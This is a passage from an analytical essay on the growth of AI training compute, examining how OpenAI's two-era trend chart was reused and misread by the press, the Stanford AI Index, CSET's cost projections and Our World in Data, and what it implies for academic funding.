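However, after pretraining models on large amounts of text, developers now train them further to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that compute for this reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. It started low, probably at less than a tenth of pretraining compute for OpenAI's o1. At that pace, it would catch up with pretraining compute within months, and its growth would then either slow or greatly increase total training compute.

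Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most recent points on the chart are outside estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this figure includes later training stages as well as pretraining. In the replies, Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, considers a figure four times lower. The disclosure does not cover every model, and Anthropic's largest may well have used more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors,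 according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). Estimates for other developers need not be wrong by the same amount.

Errors of this size barely change the long-run trend but greatly change the current one. If Epoch AI's training compute figure for Grok 4 were four times too high, the average doubling time since AlexNet would rise from 5.1 to 5.5 months, while the average since GPT-4 in March 2023 would rise from about 6 months to nearly 11.

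## How did others use the two-era picture?

### Compute used and compute needed

MIT Technology Review made a small but important change of wording when it covered the addendum. OpenAI had estimated how much compute researchers used, but the headline of Hao's article refers to the computing power "needed" to train AI, and the text refers to the amount "required".

A training run may use much more compute than its result requires, and the requirement falls as methods improve. In May 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured that fall in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. They trained newer image networks and recorded how much compute each took to match AlexNet's performance. The most efficient took 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. AlexNet's point on OpenAI's chart still shows the compute used to train it, but by then matching its performance took only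 about 10^16 FLOP.

The compute needed to match the systems at the top of the chart also fell. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute. In translation, the transformer surpassed the older Seq2Seq system three years later with 61 times less compute.

The word "needed" is easier to defend for results that nobody had achieved before. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a new capability typically takes a lot of compute to reach and less afterwards, so the first team may have needed most of what it used. OpenAI's chart can't confirm this, because it doesn't record whether a smaller run would also have worked. Some new ideas took little compute from the start. OpenAI's list of important results of this kind includes the variational autoencoder, a method for generating new data such as images, which took less than 0.0000055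 petaflop/s-days in 2013, about a thousandth of AlexNet's total.

Hao also wrote that compute had grown 300,000-fold in the last seven years. OpenAI's series covers only five years, from AlexNet to the AlphaGo programs. The same growth over seven years would mean a doubling time of 4.6 months rather than 3.4.

### The AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, an annual collection of statistics on the field, included the two eras in December 2019. It credits OpenAI with identifying "a structural break with two AI eras". In statistics, a structural break is a change in a relationship at some point in time, and researchers normally test for one. Sastry and colleagues reported no such test. They also wrote that the older results "roughly" track Moore's law, whereas the Index uses "closely". The passage leaves out the tenfold margin of error on the older estimates and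 the warning against drawing strong conclusions from them.

The Index repeated OpenAI's finding, so it is not independent confirmation. Stanford compiled it with people from OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019). One of them, Jack Clark, had helped write the addendum. He mentions belonging to the Index's steering committee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), a statement to the US Congress.

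*60 years of AI compute Moore's Law* (2019), a blog post, also attributes a much larger number to the Index, quoting page 65 as giving a net increase of about 10,000,000-fold since 2012. Stanford's report gives 300,000 on that page, and *AI Performance Now Exceeds Moore's Law Rates* (2019) had quoted that figure two days earlier. The larger number may come from extending the trend line to the present, since doubling every 3.4 months from AlexNet would have produced a ten-million-fold increase by about spring 2019. No known training run came close to that, and even GPT-3, the following year, used less than a million times as much compute as AlexNet.

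Other readers applied the doubling times to performance instead of compute. Wladawsky-Berger (2020), summarising the Index, wrote that AI "performance" had doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months since. The same substitution appears in the headline of the earlier blog post. The mistake was easy to make because Stanford had placed the compute figures in a chapter on technical performance. But compute is an input, and performance can improve much more slowly. The Index reports that the error rate on ImageNet, the image-recognition test that made AlexNet famous, fell from 28% in 2010 to less than 3% in 2016. This was a roughly tenfold improvement, while the compute used in the training runs OpenAI selected grew by a factor of many thousands.

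### A training run as expensive as the US economy

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the chart to argue that the modern trend could not last. Their policy brief, *AI and Compute*, shares its title with OpenAI's post. They treat the older line as the historical norm and the newer one as a departure from it. They date both to OpenAI's 2018 work, although the older one comes from the 2019 addendum.

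The older rate of growth was sustainable because computing kept getting cheaper. Lohn and Musser cite estimates that the compute a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s. If prices keep falling at that rate and training compute doubles every two years, the cost of the largest run doubles only about every 15 years. If training compute doubles every 3.4 months, falling prices barely slow the rise in cost.

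They took Google's cloud price for its TPU chips, which came to about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran at full speed. On that basis GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million, though they thought $4.6 million more likely, because real training runs never keep chips fully busy. They then held the price constant and followed the trend line upwards:

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend line | Comparable expense |
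|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | |

The dates change little under different assumptions. The last date would move to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Doubling the initial price would bring every date forward by 3.4 months. The supply of chips gave a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025, a single run on the trend line would have occupied every chip in every data centre for three years.

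Lohn and Musser argued that the trend had to break within two to three years, if it had not already. They did not suggest that anyone would spend the whole of US GDP on a model.

June 2026 has now passed. At their fixed price, a run that cost as much as the US economy would have taken about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is some 5,000 times lower, which at the same price would come to about $5 billion. (The true cost could be higher or lower, since chips have improved but do not run at full speed.)

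The trend did break, but well before 2022. Epoch AI dates the slowdown to around 2018. Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but this seems inconsistent with their own figures. Their trend line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when OpenAI released GPT-3, more than five times what the model had used. Even that line was low, presumably because it ran through the middle of OpenAI's results and not along the top. A line with the same slope starting from AlphaGo Zero would have reached nearly a million petaflop/s-days by GPT-3's release, and the cost of training would have matched US GDP around the end of 2024.

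Lohn and Musser's other conclusion has held up less well. They expected compute to keep growing more slowly, so they concluded that progress would probably depend more on better algorithms and specific applications than on scaling up. But compute still increased a great deal despite the slower growth. By the New York Times figure, GPT-6 Astra took about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 had six years earlier.

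### The same shape with new numbers

Later publications still divide the growth in training compute into two eras, but their figures differ from OpenAI's. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), by Veronika Samborska, gives a doubling time of roughly two years from 1950 to 2010 and about six months since then. A shorter text, available in Voronoi's *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months*, puts the earlier figure at about 21 months. Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* quotes the same passage.

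Samborska's article uses data from Epoch AI and does not cite the addendum, so it is not evidence of OpenAI's influence. Both of its growth rates and its 2010 boundary are close to those Sevilla and colleagues had found. Doubling every six months gives about a thousandfold increase over five years, compared with 205,000-fold at OpenAI's rate. The article omits the comparison with Moore's law and the claim about AI winters, the two parts of the addendum that depended most on the addendum's eleven early results.

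The six-month figure describes notable systems of all sizes, and the largest have grown a little faster. For example, according to the shorter text, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much compute as AlexNet had 11 years earlier, which implies a doubling time of five months. Even so, the largest model in Samborska's article, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2025, used less compute than Lohn and Musser's trend line gave for the end of 2021.

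The current version of the chart, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, shows which figures developers reported and which Epoch AI estimated. It also lists the criteria for including a model. One is a training cost of over a million dollars, a fixed threshold that probably adds many recent models and few old ones. Because the recent models also used a lot of compute, this criterion may make recent growth look somewhat faster than it would under one that treated all decades alike.

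### The case for academic funding

Sastry and colleagues recommended more public funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming more expensive as it required more computation. In a footnote, OpenAI refers to two earlier appeals, one to Congress and one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards.

Both date from June 2019, five months before OpenAI published the older data, and they make different arguments. In a letter to NIST, OpenAI (2019) proposed an "AI Safety Testbed" to develop common safety standards. It would have a dedicated compute cluster for assessing AI systems, a small robotics facility and software tests open to everyone, including companies. OpenAI cited no trend in compute in the letter.

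Clark cited the 300,000-fold increase in compute in his testimony to the House science committee, arguing that AI might progress faster than people expected and that its technical weaknesses could grow with the compute behind it. He asked for new university funding mainly so that universities could study problems such as bias and unsafe behaviour. He did not argue that rising costs were shutting them out of research.

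Hao made that connection more explicit by presenting OpenAI's recommendation as a way to close the resource gap between universities and companies. Hao also cited a warning from researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that the cost of deep learning was making it harder for academic laboratories to compete. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown narrowed the request to more funding for computing resources, so that academics could replicate, reproduce and extend industry research. They based this request on the 2018 analysis and did not use the pre-2012 results.

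The older data add something to the argument. If compute roughly tracked Moore's law for half a century, a university with a steady budget could have kept up by replacing its computers from time to time, and would have fallen behind only after 2012. But the 2018 post had already compared the modern trend with Moore's law without any data on early AI systems. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the first-era rate, because no ordinary research budget could have kept up with a doubling time of 3.4 months, whether compute had doubled every year or every four years before 2012.

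The recommendation depends much more on whether academics need to work at the largest scale, and OpenAI's own evidence on this is mixed. Hernandez and Brown point out that academics often make notable progress with little compute, and that their more efficient methods are promising candidates for scaling up.

Lohn and Musser used the same chart in a debate over public computing. In 2022, a US government task force was planning the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power, data and training. Lohn and Musser supported wider access to compute, especially for academics and students, but advised the task force not to treat it as the main form of help. They thought the programme was unlikely to match the largest research centres, let alone keep up with the trend. They recommended that it also teach researchers to write more efficient algorithms and manage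 large systems, and that policymakers encourage companies to give vetted outsiders access to their biggest models.

How much public money can achieve depends heavily on the growth rate. If prices stay the same, a tenfold increase in a university's compute budget makes up for 11 months of growth at OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, or about 19 months at the 5.8-month doubling time that Epoch AI found after 2018. At the first era's rate, it would have made up for more than six years of growth.
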